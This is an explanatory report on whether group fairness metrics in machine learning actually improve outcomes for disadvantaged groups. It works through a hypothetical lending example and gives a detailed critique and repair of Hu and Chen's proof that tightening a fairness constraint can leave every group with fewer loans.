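# Do group fairness metrics improve outcomes for disadvantaged groups?

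## Group fairness metrics and what it means for a group to be better off

Group fairness metrics are numbers that compare how a decision rule treats different social groups, such as the share of men and of women who get a loan, or how often a court jails defendants of each race who would have committed no crime. A rule counts as fair on a metric if the difference between groups is zero. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) dates the argument over unequal error rates to the 1950s, but most of today's metrics come from machine learning research of the past fifteen years or so. Researchers and companies use them to inspect existing systems and to build new ones in which the gap between groups must stay small. People who impose this requirement usually hope to help the group that has been treated worse. Whether it does help depends on how the gap closes and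 on what counts as help.

### From a score to a decision

A lending model usually gives each applicant a score, such as a credit score, and the bank lends to the applicants who score above a threshold it chooses. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, uses a hypothetical bank that earns $300 on a loan that is repaid and loses $700 on a default. If an applicant's chance of repaying is *p*, the bank expects to make 300*p* − 700(1 − *p*) dollars, which is positive when *p* is above 0.7. So a bank that wants only profit, and whose scores are accurate, sets its threshold at a 70% chance of repayment. Lowering the threshold means more loans to people who default, while raising it means turning away more people who would have repaid.

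No real score perfectly separates people who would repay from people who would default, so the bank rejects some repayers and approves some defaulters. Four rates describe how these mistakes affect a group. The base rate is the share of the group who would repay. The selection rate is the share who get the favourable decision, here a loan. The true positive rate is the share of would-be repayers whom the bank approves, and the false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves.

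A hypothetical bank receives loan applications from two groups of 100 people each. In group A, 60 people would repay, and the bank approves 60 applicants, 54 of whom would repay. In group B, 40 people would repay, and the bank approves 35 applicants, 30 of whom would repay.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 points |
| Selection rate | 60 of 100 (60%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 25 points |
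| True positive rate | 54 of 60 (90%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 15 points |
| False positive rate | 6 of 40 (15%) | 5 of 60 (8.3%) | 6.7 points |

(The example grants the bank's critics a luxury. A real bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so anyone computing the last two rows outside a textbook has to estimate them.)

### The metrics

Demographic parity, sometimes called statistical parity, means equal selection rates. The bank's rates differ by 25 percentage points. *Algorithmic Fairness: Not a Purely Technical but Socio-Technical Property* (2025) discusses demographic parity alongside the "80% rule", a related legal rule of thumb under which one group's selection rate must be at least 0.8 of the other's. The bank's ratio is 35/60, or 0.58.

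*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) criticizes demographic parity for two reasons. A bank can satisfy it while choosing borrowers carefully in group A and carelessly in group B, as long as it approves the same percentage of each group. A bank that predicted repayment perfectly, and approved exactly the 60 people in A and the 40 in B who would repay, would miss parity by 20 points. The paper instead proposes equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, meaning that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. The bank in our example has a gap of 15 points on this metric.

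Predictive equality means equal false positive rates, and the gap in those rates is 6.7 points. The idea matters most in criminal justice. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) studied COMPAS, a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more than twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled high-risk. A positive decision there means detention, so a high false positive rate is clearly a burden. In lending, a false positive is a loan that the borrower will fail to repay, and it is much less clear whether a group should want more of those.

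Error-rate parity, which Hardt and colleagues call "equalized odds," means that groups have both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Cruz and Hardt measure the violation by the larger of the two gaps, so the bank is 15 points away from parity.

When base rates differ between groups, a system that is fair by some of these metrics will be unfair by others. If a group has base rate *b*, true positive rate *t* and false positive rate *f*, its selection rate is *bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*. If groups A and B have the same *t* and the same *f*, their selection rates differ by (*b*<sub>A</sub> − *b*<sub>B</sub>)(*t* − *f*), which is zero only when the base rates match or when *t* equals *f*, which would make the score useless. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) cites a similar result by Alexandra Chouldechova, that when base rates differ, a rule cannot in general have equal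 error rates and also make approvals that are equally reliable in each group.

Designers rarely demand a gap of exactly zero, because perfect equality involves trade-offs and is usually impossible to achieve with finite data (Yang, Chang and Chen, *Fairness May Backfire*, 2026). They instead set a tolerance, ε, which is the largest gap they will accept. Hu and Chen's *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2020) gives the general form, which takes some average measure of how the rule performs in each group and requires the absolute difference between groups to be at most ε. A smaller ε is a stricter requirement. With ε at 0.20, the example bank passes on equal opportunity but fails on demographic parity. With ε at 0.10, it fails on both.

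### Finding a gap and forbidding one

An auditor who computes the 15-point gap learns something about the bank but does not change what the bank does. Because the gap is estimated from a sample, it can fall on the wrong side of the tolerance ε by chance. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, therefore build separate procedures for an auditor who must avoid accusing an innocent firm and for one who must avoid missing a guilty one.

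A designer can also use the same inequality as a fairness constraint, choosing the rule with the smallest loss from errors among all rules whose gap is at most ε. Corbett-Davies and colleagues worked this out for pretrial detention. With no constraint, the rule that best serves public safety, net of the burdens of detention, applies one risk threshold to every defendant. Under demographic parity or predictive equality, the best rule uses a different threshold for each race. A court might, for example, detain white defendants who score above 4 out of 10 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. Because a constraint changes the decisions for particular people, one has to ask whose decisions change and in which direction.

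In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) support using these metrics to audit systems but object to using them to design systems. A gap between groups is a useful warning that a system may be harming people in different ways. But they argue that once a firm uses the gap to choose which model to deploy, Goodhart's law applies, and the gap stops being a good measure because it has become a target.

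### Three ways to close the same gap

Suppose a regulator tells the example bank to equalise true positive rates exactly. The bank could approve six more repayers in group B, which raises B's rate to 36 of 40, or 90%. It could reject nine more repayers in group A, which lowers A's rate to 45 of 60, or 75%. Or it could lower both groups' rates to 60% by rejecting eighteen more repayers in A and six more in B.

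| | A approved | B approved | True positive rates (A, B) | Equal opportunity gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 35 | 90%, 75% | 15 points | 25 points |
| Approve 6 more repayers in B | 60 | 41 | 90%, 90% | 0 | 19 points |
| Reject 9 repayers in A | 51 | 35 | 75%, 75% | 0 | 16 points |
| Cut both groups to 60% | 42 | 29 | 60%, 60% | 0 | 13 points |

The equal opportunity gap is zero in all three cases, but group B gains in only one. The demographic parity gap doesn't help choose between the remedies, because worse remedies have smaller gaps. Someone who saw only these two gaps would choose the last row, where 24 creditworthy people lose their loans and no one else gains one.

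This is a feature of every metric that compares groups only with each other. Equality fixes the difference and leaves the level open, as Mittelstadt and colleagues stress; a bank that lends to nobody satisfies all the metrics above. What settles the level is whatever else the designer wants. Go back to the bank that makes $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default. If it could recognise six more repayers in group B it would have approved them already, for an extra $1,800. More likely it has to lower B's threshold and take what comes, say six repayers and four defaulters, at a net loss of $1,000. Raising A's threshold might shut out nine repayers and three defaulters, at a net loss of $600. Both moves equalise the true positive rates. If those were the only choices, a bank that cared about profit would take the one that does nothing for B. (Given a free hand it would probably do some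 of each, which is also the usual pattern that Mittelstadt and colleagues describe.)

### Measures of being better off

So far, "gains" has meant "gets more loans". Hu and Chen use this simplest measure of group welfare, defining it as the share of a group's members who receive the favourable decision. It suits cases where nearly everyone wants the same outcome, such as a job offer. It also assumes that approval is always good for the person approved. Hu and Chen acknowledge this and add that the definition can be changed to count some approvals as harmful.

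*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) analyzes fairness in terms of costs, which shows that a metric already contains a view of welfare. If every rejection costs the applicant the same amount, the gap between the two groups' average costs is the demographic parity gap. If a rejection hurts only people who would have repaid, the gap becomes a variant of equal opportunity. The chosen cost can also be used in different ways. An egalitarian measure is the difference between the groups' costs, while a Rawlsian measure, after the philosopher John Rawls, is the cost to the worse-off group alone. In the example, the Rawlsian measure distinguishes the three remedies that the equal opportunity gap could not. The worse-off group is B, with 65 rejections. Approving six more repayers in B lowers that number to 59, rejecting more people in A leaves it at 65, and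 cutting approvals in both groups raises it to 71.

Another measure subtracts the harm of wrong approvals from the benefit of right ones. Suppose a repaid loan is worth +1 to the borrower and a default −2, since a default can leave the borrower with a debt and a damaged credit record. Group B starts with 30 repaid loans and 5 defaults, for a total of 20. The bank then lowers B's threshold as above and approves six more borrowers who repay and four more who default. B's selection rate rises from 35% to 45%. Its true positive rate of 90% and false positive rate of 15% (9 of 60) match A's, so the bank has achieved full error-rate parity, but B's total has fallen to 36 − 18 = 18. B would come out ahead if a default hurt less than 1.5 times as much as a repaid loan helps.

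In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) measure how people's situations change some time after the decision. In their model, a borrower's credit score rises by a fixed amount after repayment and falls by a fixed amount after default. To calculate the change in a group's average score, they multiply three quantities for each score level and add up the results: the share of the group at that level, the chance that the bank approves someone there, and the expected change in that person's score. The arithmetic is nearly the same as in the previous paragraph, but an investigator could in principle observe the result a few years later. Their basic version treats refused applicants as unaffected, which is defensible for credit scores but harder to defend for, say, university admission. They note that the formula can be extended to cover refused applicants.

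Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, want to judge fairness by real inequalities, such as differences in long-term unemployment. In their Swiss data from 2003, 43.6% of newly unemployed women became long-term unemployed, against 39.7% of men. Equalising a model's predictions might narrow that 3.9-point gap, widen it or leave it unchanged. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes a similar criticism, that the standard criteria cover only the decision, not what follows from it, and so rest on a very narrow idea of what benefits people.

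Services such as medical care or job training should be judged by how much help a group receives relative to its need. If one group is sicker, referring all groups at equal rates leaves it with too little care. But need is hard to measure. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe triage systems that used past health spending as a proxy for illness. The systems underestimated how ill minority patients were, because these patients had had less access to care and so less had been spent on them. Any true positive rate calculated from such a proxy contains the same error.

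Whether a prediction is favourable can even depend on the policy for using it. Zezulka and Genin contrast officials who give training to the people at highest risk of long-term unemployment with officials who consider those people beyond help. Both could use the same predictions, but a jobseeker wrongly classified as high-risk would get extra help from the first group and be denied help by the second.

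### Better off than what?

Whether a group is "better off" depends on the baseline, and researchers use different ones. The most common is the unconstrained model, the rule the decision maker would use without a fairness constraint. Liu and colleagues say that a policy does "relative harm" when a group's average score ends up lower than it would under a profit-maximising lender, and "active harm" when the average score falls. By these definitions, the drop in B's total from 20 to 18 is only relative harm, since 18 is still above zero. Hu and Chen often compare a strict constraint with a slightly looser one, which is the natural choice for someone deciding how strict to make the constraint.

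The remaining baseline is what people did before the model was introduced. Zezulka and Genin insist on this baseline, which can change the conclusion about whether a group is better off. If human loan officers used to approve only 25 people in group B, then even the harshest remedy in the table is an improvement, because it leaves B with 29 loans. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite experimental evidence on this comparison from Virginia, where a study randomly chose pretrial agencies to adopt guidelines based on a risk tool. Defendants at those agencies were nearly twice as likely to be released before trial. But such a study compares the tool with earlier practice, so it cannot show the effect of adding a fairness constraint to the tool.

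Comparisons with an unconstrained model can also mislead if the constrained model uses a better underlying score. Cruz and Hardt think this has distorted many published results. They propose removing the constraint from each constrained model by resetting its thresholds purely for accuracy, then using the result as the baseline. They trained 11,000 models, mostly on US census data, and found that adjusting group thresholds on the most accurate score matched or beat every rival method they could test. When a constraint is reported to have made a model both fairer and more accurate, it is worth checking whether the two models used the same underlying score.

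An outcome is Pareto-dominated when another available outcome is worse for nobody and better for somebody. If we count only the two groups of applicants and their selection rates, the bank's original rule dominates the remedy that rejects nine people in A. It dominates the cut to both groups more decisively, because both groups lose. The Pareto principle, which Hu and Chen describe as a standard requirement in welfare economics, rules out preferring an outcome when everyone affected would be at least as well off under the alternative.

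Many computer science papers also describe models as "Pareto-optimal", but in a different sense. Cruz and Hardt trade accuracy against the size of the gap, and Valdrighi and colleagues trade the decision maker's losses against an unfairness score. A model can be optimal in that sense, with no way to shrink the gap further at the same accuracy, and still leave both groups of applicants with fewer loans than before.

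Levelling down means closing a gap by making one or more groups worse off without making the disadvantaged group better off. The second and third remedies both do this. Mittelstadt and colleagues also use the term when the disadvantaged group does gain, as long as the other group's loss did not contribute to that gain. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether equality achieved this way has any value.

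### Which group is the disadvantaged one?

People usually call a group disadvantaged if it has a history of worse treatment, but technical papers often use the term for whichever group has the lower rate under the model being studied. Yang and colleagues define it this way, and they note that which group counts as disadvantaged can change when the designer removes group membership from the model's inputs. A theorem about "the disadvantaged group" in this sense can't be applied to women or Black borrowers without first checking that they are the group with the lower rate.

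Which group counts as better off can depend on the metric. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, on the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark for predicting income. Men were the advantaged group by selection rate and true positive rate, but women were the advantaged group by true negative rate, the share of actual negatives that the model classifies correctly. Enforcing equal true negative rates made the model perform worse for women.

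Some of this is a matter of labels. The bank's true negative rate, the share of defaulters it refuses, is 85% in A and 91.7% in B, so B gets the better service if we judge by accuracy. But the false positive rate is one minus the true negative rate, which makes it 15% in A and 8.3% in B. Yang and colleagues, who treat approval as the favourable outcome, would call A the advantaged group because a larger share of its defaulters get loans.

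### The presumption

This report examines the belief that meeting a group fairness metric improves outcomes for a historically disadvantaged group. People who propose these metrics do not necessarily hold this belief. Hardt and colleagues, for instance, offered theirs as a way to detect and remove discrimination. They argued that it moves the burden of poor predictions from the protected group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to collect better data. Someone might also value equal treatment for its own sake, regardless of who gains.

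Still, the belief is common enough that its critics take it as their starting point. Liu and colleagues call it "conventional wisdom" that fairness criteria promote the long-term well-being of the groups they aim to protect, and note that this is often not backed by a rigorous argument. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed set of principles, but conclude from its stated values and early case studies that its presumptive aim is "to improve outcomes for historically disadvantaged or marginalised groups". Yang and colleagues repeated that description in March 2026. Hu and Chen had already questioned in 2020 whether fairness constraints serve marginalised groups, and proved that a stricter constraint can leave every group with fewer favourable decisions. By November 2026, Valdrighi and colleagues cited as established background a body of work in which fairness interventions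 fail to help the disadvantaged group or even harm it over time.

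## Hu and Chen's proof that a stricter constraint can leave groups worse off

Hu and Chen asked how fairness constraints can harm the people being classified, whereas critics usually focus on the decision maker's loss of accuracy. They added a standard fairness constraint to a standard classifier and tracked how each person's decision changed as the constraint tightened. They concluded that tightening the constraint can leave every group with fewer favourable decisions. This is correct, but one step of the published proof needs repair, and there is little evidence that such harm is common.

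### The premises

The argument treats each decision as the allocation of a good that everyone wants, so a group's welfare is simply its selection rate.

Write *h*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) = +1 if person *i* gets the favourable decision and −1 if not. The welfare of group *k*, which has *n<sub>k</sub>* members, is then

*W<sub>k</sub>* = (1/*n<sub>k</sub>*) Σ (*h*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) + 1)/2,

with the sum running over the group's members. An approval adds 1 and a refusal adds 0. It makes no difference which members get the approvals, or whether they were the right ones to approve.

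The decision maker, whom Hu and Chen call the learner, minimizes its own loss from errors subject to the constraint, without regard for either group's welfare. Hu and Chen count the learner as an interested party alongside the groups, so the numbers to track at each tolerance ε are the learner's loss *p*(ε) and the two groups' selection rates, *W*<sub>0</sub>(ε) and *W*<sub>1</sub>(ε).

### The classifier

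Their learner uses a soft-margin support vector machine. Like any linear classifier, it multiplies each of a person's features *x* by a weight in θ, then adds up the results and a constant *b* to get a score *s* = θ·*x* + *b*. People with positive scores get the favourable decision. The boundary is the set of points where the score is zero, which is a straight line if there are two features.

If one straight boundary separates the people who would repay from the people who would default, many others usually do too. A support vector machine picks the boundary with the widest empty strip around it. By convention, the edges of the strip lie where the score *s* is +1 and −1, so every repayer should score at least 1 and every defaulter at most −1. With *y* = +1 for a repayer and *y* = −1 for a defaulter, both requirements become *ys* ≥ 1. The strip is 2/‖θ‖ wide, so the support vector machine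 widens it by making ‖θ‖ small.

Real data overlap, and no boundary keeps everyone out of the strip. The soft-margin version lets people fall short at a price. A person's shortfall, or slack, is ξ = max(0, 1 − *ys*), and the learner minimises

½‖θ‖² + *C* Σ ξ<sub>i</sub>,

where *C* is the price of a unit of slack. Slack is not the same thing as a wrong decision. A repayer who scores 0.5 has a slack of 0.5 and sits inside the strip, but the score is positive, so the bank still lends. The bank turns a repayer away only when the slack exceeds 1.

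### The constraint

A cap on the gap in selection rates would be the obvious constraint to add. Unfortunately, selection rates jump whenever someone crosses the boundary, which makes the best rule hard to find. Hu and Chen instead use a smoother stand-in that Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, introduced for this purpose. It caps the covariance between group membership and the score, which serves as the person's signed distance from the boundary:

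| (1/*n*) Σ (*z<sub>i</sub>* − *z̄*)(θ·*x<sub>i</sub>* + *b*) | ≤ ε.

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other, and *z̄* is the first group's share of the *n* people. (The 2020 paper cites a later article by the same team, *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2016), but the covariance there covers only misclassified people. The 2019 version cites the right one.)

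The left-hand side of the formula simplifies to *z̄*(1 − *z̄*) times the difference between the two groups' average scores. So ε limits a difference in average scores, and a tolerance of 0.05 does not mean a five-point gap in selection rates. The constant *b* drops out because raising everyone's score by the same amount does not change the difference between the averages.

### Ten applicants

A small invented example shows how the harm arises. A bank knows only each applicant's savings index *x*, which can be 0, 1 or 2. Group A has five applicants: two repayers with *x* = 2, one repayer, Ann, with *x* = 1, and two defaulters with *x* = 0. Group B has one repayer, Ben, with *x* = 1 and four defaulters with *x* = 0. The penalty on slack is *C* = 1 per unit.

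With no constraint, the best rule is *s* = 2*x* − 1, which makes no mistakes and approves three people in A and one in B. The average of *x* is 1.0 in A and 0.2 in B, and each group is half the total, so the covariance is ¼ × 0.8θ = 0.2θ. The best rule has θ = 2, so its covariance is 0.4. If ε is below 0.4, the bank must reduce θ to 5ε.

The constant *b* stays at −1 throughout. Raising it would push six defaulters into the strip and reduce the slack of at most four repayers, while lowering it would only increase the repayers' slack.

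| ε | Rule | Score at *x* = 2 | Ann and Ben's score | Approved in A | Approved in B | Bank's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2*x* − 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2.00 |
| 0.30 | 1.5*x* − 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2.13 |
| 0.16 | 0.8*x* − 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3.52 |
| 0.08 | 0.4*x* − 1 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5.68 |

Between 0.40 and 0.20, tightening the constraint makes the bank worse off but doesn't change who gets a loan. Just below 0.20, Ann and Ben both lose their loans. As the rows for 0.30 and 0.16 show, group A, group B and the bank are all worse off under the stricter constraint. The gap in selection rates is 40 points in both rows, so the metric doesn't improve either. The gap reaches zero only below 0.10, where nobody gets a loan.

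The constraint does this by limiting the bank's use of savings, the only information it has about applicants. Savings predict repayment but also differ between the groups, so the bank can bring the groups' average scores together only by giving savings less weight. It can then barely distinguish applicants who would repay from those who wouldn't, and because it knows that most would default, it refuses them all.

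One might blame the covariance, since a cap on the real metric could behave better. Here it behaves no better. Every cut-off on *x* that divides the applicants leaves a 40-point gap in selection rates. A bank with any smaller tolerance must either lend to all ten, which means six mistakes, or lend to none, which means four. If it wants the fewest mistakes, it lends to none. (The bank in this example cannot see who belongs to which group, and that turns out to matter a great deal.)

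### The general argument

Hu and Chen prove a result for any dataset by using the multipliers that come with the solution to this kind of optimisation problem. Each person *i* has a multiplier μ<sub>i</sub>, between 0 and *C*, which measures how strongly that person's margin requirement affects the boundary. Its value depends on where the person lies relative to the margin.

| Position | *ys* | Multiplier | Hu and Chen's name for the set |
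|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of the strip, on the correct side | above 1 | 0 | Free |
| Exactly on the strip's edge | 1 | between 0 and *C* | Margin |
| Short of the edge | below 1 | *C* | Error |

Their Lemma 3.2 states that every multiplier traces a chain of straight segments as ε changes. Everyone in the margin set satisfies *ys* = 1 exactly. Written out, those conditions are linear equations in the multipliers, *b* and ε, and together with one balancing condition there are as many equations as unknowns. Solving them gives each person *j* in the margin a constant rate of change *r<sub>j</sub>*:

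μ<sub>j</sub>(ε + Δε) = μ<sub>j</sub>(ε) + *r<sub>j</sub>*Δε.

Everyone else's multiplier stays at 0 or *C*. This goes on until somebody enters or leaves the margin, at what Hu and Chen call a breakpoint. There the equations change and so do the slopes, but no multiplier jumps, so the segments join up. (The lemma needs a technical condition that the ten applicants fail. With a single feature, multipliers can jump. The scores still move in straight lines.)

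Proposition 3.3 gives a formula for how far ε can move before the next breakpoint. Within that range nobody changes sets, and Hu and Chen infer that nobody's decision changes either. The learner's loss still rises as ε shrinks, provided the constraint binds, meaning that it restricts the learner's choice. They conclude in Corollary 3.4 that tightening the constraint within such a range helps neither group and makes the learner worse off. This happens in the ten-applicant example when ε is between 0.40 and 0.30.

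Proposition 3.5 covers the breakpoints, where shrinking ε makes one person change sets. If a repayer moves from the margin set to the error set, Hu and Chen interpret this as the bank starting to refuse someone it used to approve. If a defaulter moves from the error set to the margin set, they interpret it as the bank no longer approving someone by mistake. In both cases one person loses a favourable decision, nobody else's decision changes, and the learner's loss does not fall, so the outcome at the looser tolerance Pareto-dominates the new one. If either move is reversed, the person gains a favourable decision, and neither outcome dominates because a group is better off but the learner is worse off.

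Theorem 3.6 follows quickly. A decision maker who always prefers the outcome with the smaller ε will sometimes prefer one that is better for nobody and worse for somebody, which violates the Pareto principle. Corollary 3.4 is enough to prove this, since the learner counts as somebody. But few people would drop a fairness constraint just because it lowers a bank's profit without yet helping anyone. Proposition 3.5 should worry supporters of these constraints more, because in it an applicant loses out.

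### A gap in the proof, and a repair

The proof of Proposition 3.5 assumes that anyone whose multiplier is at its maximum, μ = *C*, has been misclassified. Everyone the learner misclassifies does have μ = *C*, but so do many people who are inside the strip and classified correctly. Hu and Chen make this assumption after noting in their appendix that a margin violation "need not correspond to a classification error".

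When a repayer moves from the margin set to the error set, their score slips from 1 to, say, 0.99, and the bank still lends to them. A defaulter moving the other way loses the loan when their score passes zero, before it reaches −1 and they change sets. Proposition 3.5 is therefore false as stated, because the bank's decision about a person does not change at the breakpoint where that person changes sets. Decisions change when a score crosses zero, which can happen in the middle of a range that Proposition 3.3 describes as stable. Ann and Ben fall short of the edge as soon as ε drops below 0.40, but they keep their loans until it drops below 0.20.

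The argument still holds with a small change. Between breakpoints, θ and *b* are linear in ε because they depend linearly on the multipliers and on ε. Each person's score is therefore piecewise linear in ε, and decisions change only where a score crosses zero. Barring ties, only one person's score crosses at a time. When someone's score falls through zero as ε shrinks, that person loses a favourable decision, everyone else's decision stays the same, and the learner's loss is higher than before, as Proposition 3.5 requires. The stable ranges now run from one crossing to the next, and Corollary 3.4 holds on them. The example of Ann and Ben shows that such crossings occur, so Theorem 3.6 still holds.

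The repair also shows that each crossing moves only one person, and so lowers only one group's selection rate. For both groups to lose, at least one person in each must fall below zero with no offsetting gains in between. Ann and Ben fall together only because their features are identical, and Hu and Chen's proposition assumes there are no such ties. Hu and Chen have no separate theorem guaranteeing a run of losses that hits both groups, and rely on an experiment to show one.

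### What happened on the Adult data

The experiment uses the Adult income data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Hu and Chen imagine a lender using this prediction to decide who gets credit, so everyone wants a positive prediction. They then track how women's and men's selection rates change with ε.

The constraint stops binding at about ε = 0.175, so larger values don't change the learner's decisions. Below that, tightening the constraint generally raised women's selection rate and lowered men's, but neither rate moved steadily in one direction. At some points both groups lose as the constraint tightens, and Hu and Chen mark examples on their graph. They suggest that someone who puts welfare ahead of parity may prefer the outcome with ε near 0.045 to the one with ε near 0.015.

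These tolerances can be turned back into differences in average score. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, count 32,650 men and 16,192 women in the full dataset, which makes *z̄*(1 − *z̄*) about 0.22. If Hu and Chen's sample had the same mix, the constraint began to bind when the groups' average scores were about 0.79 apart, and their two example tolerances correspond to differences of about 0.20 and 0.07. The strip is 2 units wide on the same scale.

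On the only dataset in the paper, the conventional view was mostly right about direction. Hu and Chen write that constraints "often fail to translate into improved outcomes" and call the frequency of dominated solutions troublesome, but they don't report that frequency or describe the depth of the dips in terms a reader could judge. If the dip comes from a single crossing, it is one woman out of 16,192, or less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A preference for a constraint of 0.045 over one of 0.015 is also compatible with women doing better under both than under no constraint.

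The curves have a further problem, which comes from the same confusion about slack. The published algorithm counts a high earner as approved if μ is below *C*, and a low earner as approved if μ equals *C*, regardless of the sign of their score. If the code that produced the curves does the same, it miscounts everyone who is inside the strip but on the correct side of the boundary. It records a high earner who scores 0.5 as refused, and a low earner who scores −0.5 as approved. Some of the women's recorded gain could therefore come from low-earning women whose scores rose from below −1 to just above it, and whom the lender would still turn down. The miscounting could also hide real gains or exaggerate the dips. Without a recount based on the scores, the graph is weak evidence that selection rates rose or fell.

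Other work on the same data gives some reason to take the harm seriously when the constraint is very strict. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, compared several ways of training a fair classifier on Adult. Every method that got the true gap in selection rates close to zero ended up near the constant classifier, which gives everybody the same answer. Most people in Adult earn less than $50,000, so the constant answer with the fewest mistakes is no, as it was for the ten applicants. However, their classifiers were not identical to Hu and Chen's, and most designers don't demand near-perfect parity.

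### The covariance as a stand-in

Hu and Chen say that the covariance approximates the intended fairness constraints well. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2018), in *Fairness-aware Classification*, object that its inventors never showed how it relates to the classic metrics, which are what people really care about. *Fairness Constraints* does offer one link, claiming that a rule with equal selection rates will have a covariance near zero in a large enough sample, but this is not true in general. Suppose 40% of each group gets approved, but the approved people score 3 in one group and 1 in the other, and everyone else scores −1. Selection rates are equal, but the average scores are 0.8 apart, so the covariance is not zero.

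The opposite failure, in which a rule passes despite unequal selection rates, is worse for anyone relying on the constraint. Suppose groups A and B have ten people each. In group A, nine people score 1 and one scores −9. In group B, nine score −1 and one scores 9. Both averages are zero, so the covariance is zero and the rule passes at any tolerance, even though it selects 90% of group A and 10% of group B.

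Lohaus and colleagues show that this happens with trained classifiers, and they trace part of the problem to the missing *b*. Raising or lowering everyone's score by the same amount can change the gap in selection rates a great deal without changing the covariance. They also find that constraining the covariance has almost no effect on the true gap when the classifier is flexible enough to bend its boundary around individuals. Such a classifier can satisfy the constraint by moving a few people's scores a long way, which hardly changes the selection rates. Hu and Chen point out that their method extends to curved boundaries, but this evidence suggests that the covariance is least informative in those cases.

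Yao and colleagues attribute the distortion to people far from the boundary. A person who scores 10 adds as much to the covariance as ten people who score 1, although each of the eleven gets one loan. In the Adult dataset, 7.6% of the test points lay unusually far from the boundary, almost all of them on the positive side. Replacing the raw score with an S-shaped function that flattens out at 0 and 1 limits how much any one person can contribute. In their tests on three datasets, this reduced the true gap in selection rates more than the unbounded stand-ins did.

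A defender of fairness constraints could fairly object that the Adult experiment tests a poor imitation of demographic parity, and that a dip in women's selection rate between two values of ε might vanish under the real metric. Hu and Chen's general point is harder to dismiss. They note that the multipliers move in straight segments under any constraint in which ε enters the linear part of the dual problem (the version of the optimisation written in terms of the multipliers). They add that this covers several other stand-ins, including ones for equal opportunity. Where the paths are not straight, the point still holds if they sometimes turn back. The ten applicants also lose their loans under the true metric as well as under the covariance.

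### What the learner's loss can and cannot tell a designer

Designers commonly judge a constraint by how much it increases the learner's loss. Hu and Chen compute this as a shadow price, the rate at which the learner's loss would fall if ε rose slightly. The higher the shadow price, the more the loss rises when the constraint is tightened slightly and falls when it is loosened slightly.

The shadow price does not reflect what happens to applicants. In the example, the last two borrowers lose their loans as ε falls past 0.10, but the shadow price passes smoothly through 27.5 at that point. A bank watching only its own loss would not notice the change, nor would someone watching only ε.

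Hu and Chen propose computing the groups' selection rates for every ε from 0 to 1 and looking at the whole curve before choosing a value. Their algorithm starts from the solution at ε = 0 and moves from one breakpoint to the next, which takes about as much computation as fitting a single support vector machine. It needs to be corrected to count approvals by the sign of the score, but the scores can be recovered from the multipliers it tracks. A designer could use a corrected version to check whether a planned value of ε falls in a dip in the curve, even if they doubt the rest of the paper.

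### Reading a classifier for its values

Hu and Chen began the project by asking, in *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification* (2018), what a society would have to value for a classifier's decisions to be the best ones available. They borrowed a problem from welfare economics, in which a planner has a fixed number of loans and wants to maximise Σ *w<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub>*, where *u<sub>i</sub>* is person *i*'s wellbeing and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight society gives it. Economists usually choose the weights and work out who should get the loans. Hu and Chen instead took the classifier's approvals as given and looked for weights that would justify them.

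The implied weight rises with a person's score and falls with how much the person would gain from a loan. Suppose a loan adds three units of wellbeing to a poor applicant and one unit to a rich applicant, and the classifier scores the two equally. A planner who is also indifferent between them must count each unit of the rich applicant's wellbeing three times as much. A fairness constraint changes the scores, so it shifts weight from some people to others. The 2019 version gives a more general form, in which each weight is inversely proportional to the person's gain from a little more of the good, and adds the Pareto result. By 2020 the Pareto result was the main finding and the weights were in the appendix.

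The weights are a way of interpreting a rule, but we can't use them to infer what a bank actually values, because with yes-or-no decisions many different sets of weights would lead the planner to the same approvals. A planner can favour the worse-off by giving them large weights. But one limit of this kind of welfare measure is that, as long as no weight is negative, the planner never gains by taking loans from one group without giving anything to another, however wide the gap between them.

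Someone who wants to close the gap anyway needs a reason that the weighted sum leaves out. Hu and Chen accept that such reasons exist. "In some cases, the gap between groups is itself objectionable," they write, and reducing it can matter more than raising the disadvantaged group's selection rate. They object to designers who have no such reason in mind and tighten the constraint because they assume the group will benefit.

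## When the rule may or may not use group membership

The bank that took away Ann's and Ben's loans could not see applicants' groups. If it could have seen them, it would have equalised the selection rates with only two mistakes, by refusing two repayers in A, approving two defaulters in B, or doing one of each. Ben would have kept his loan in all three cases.

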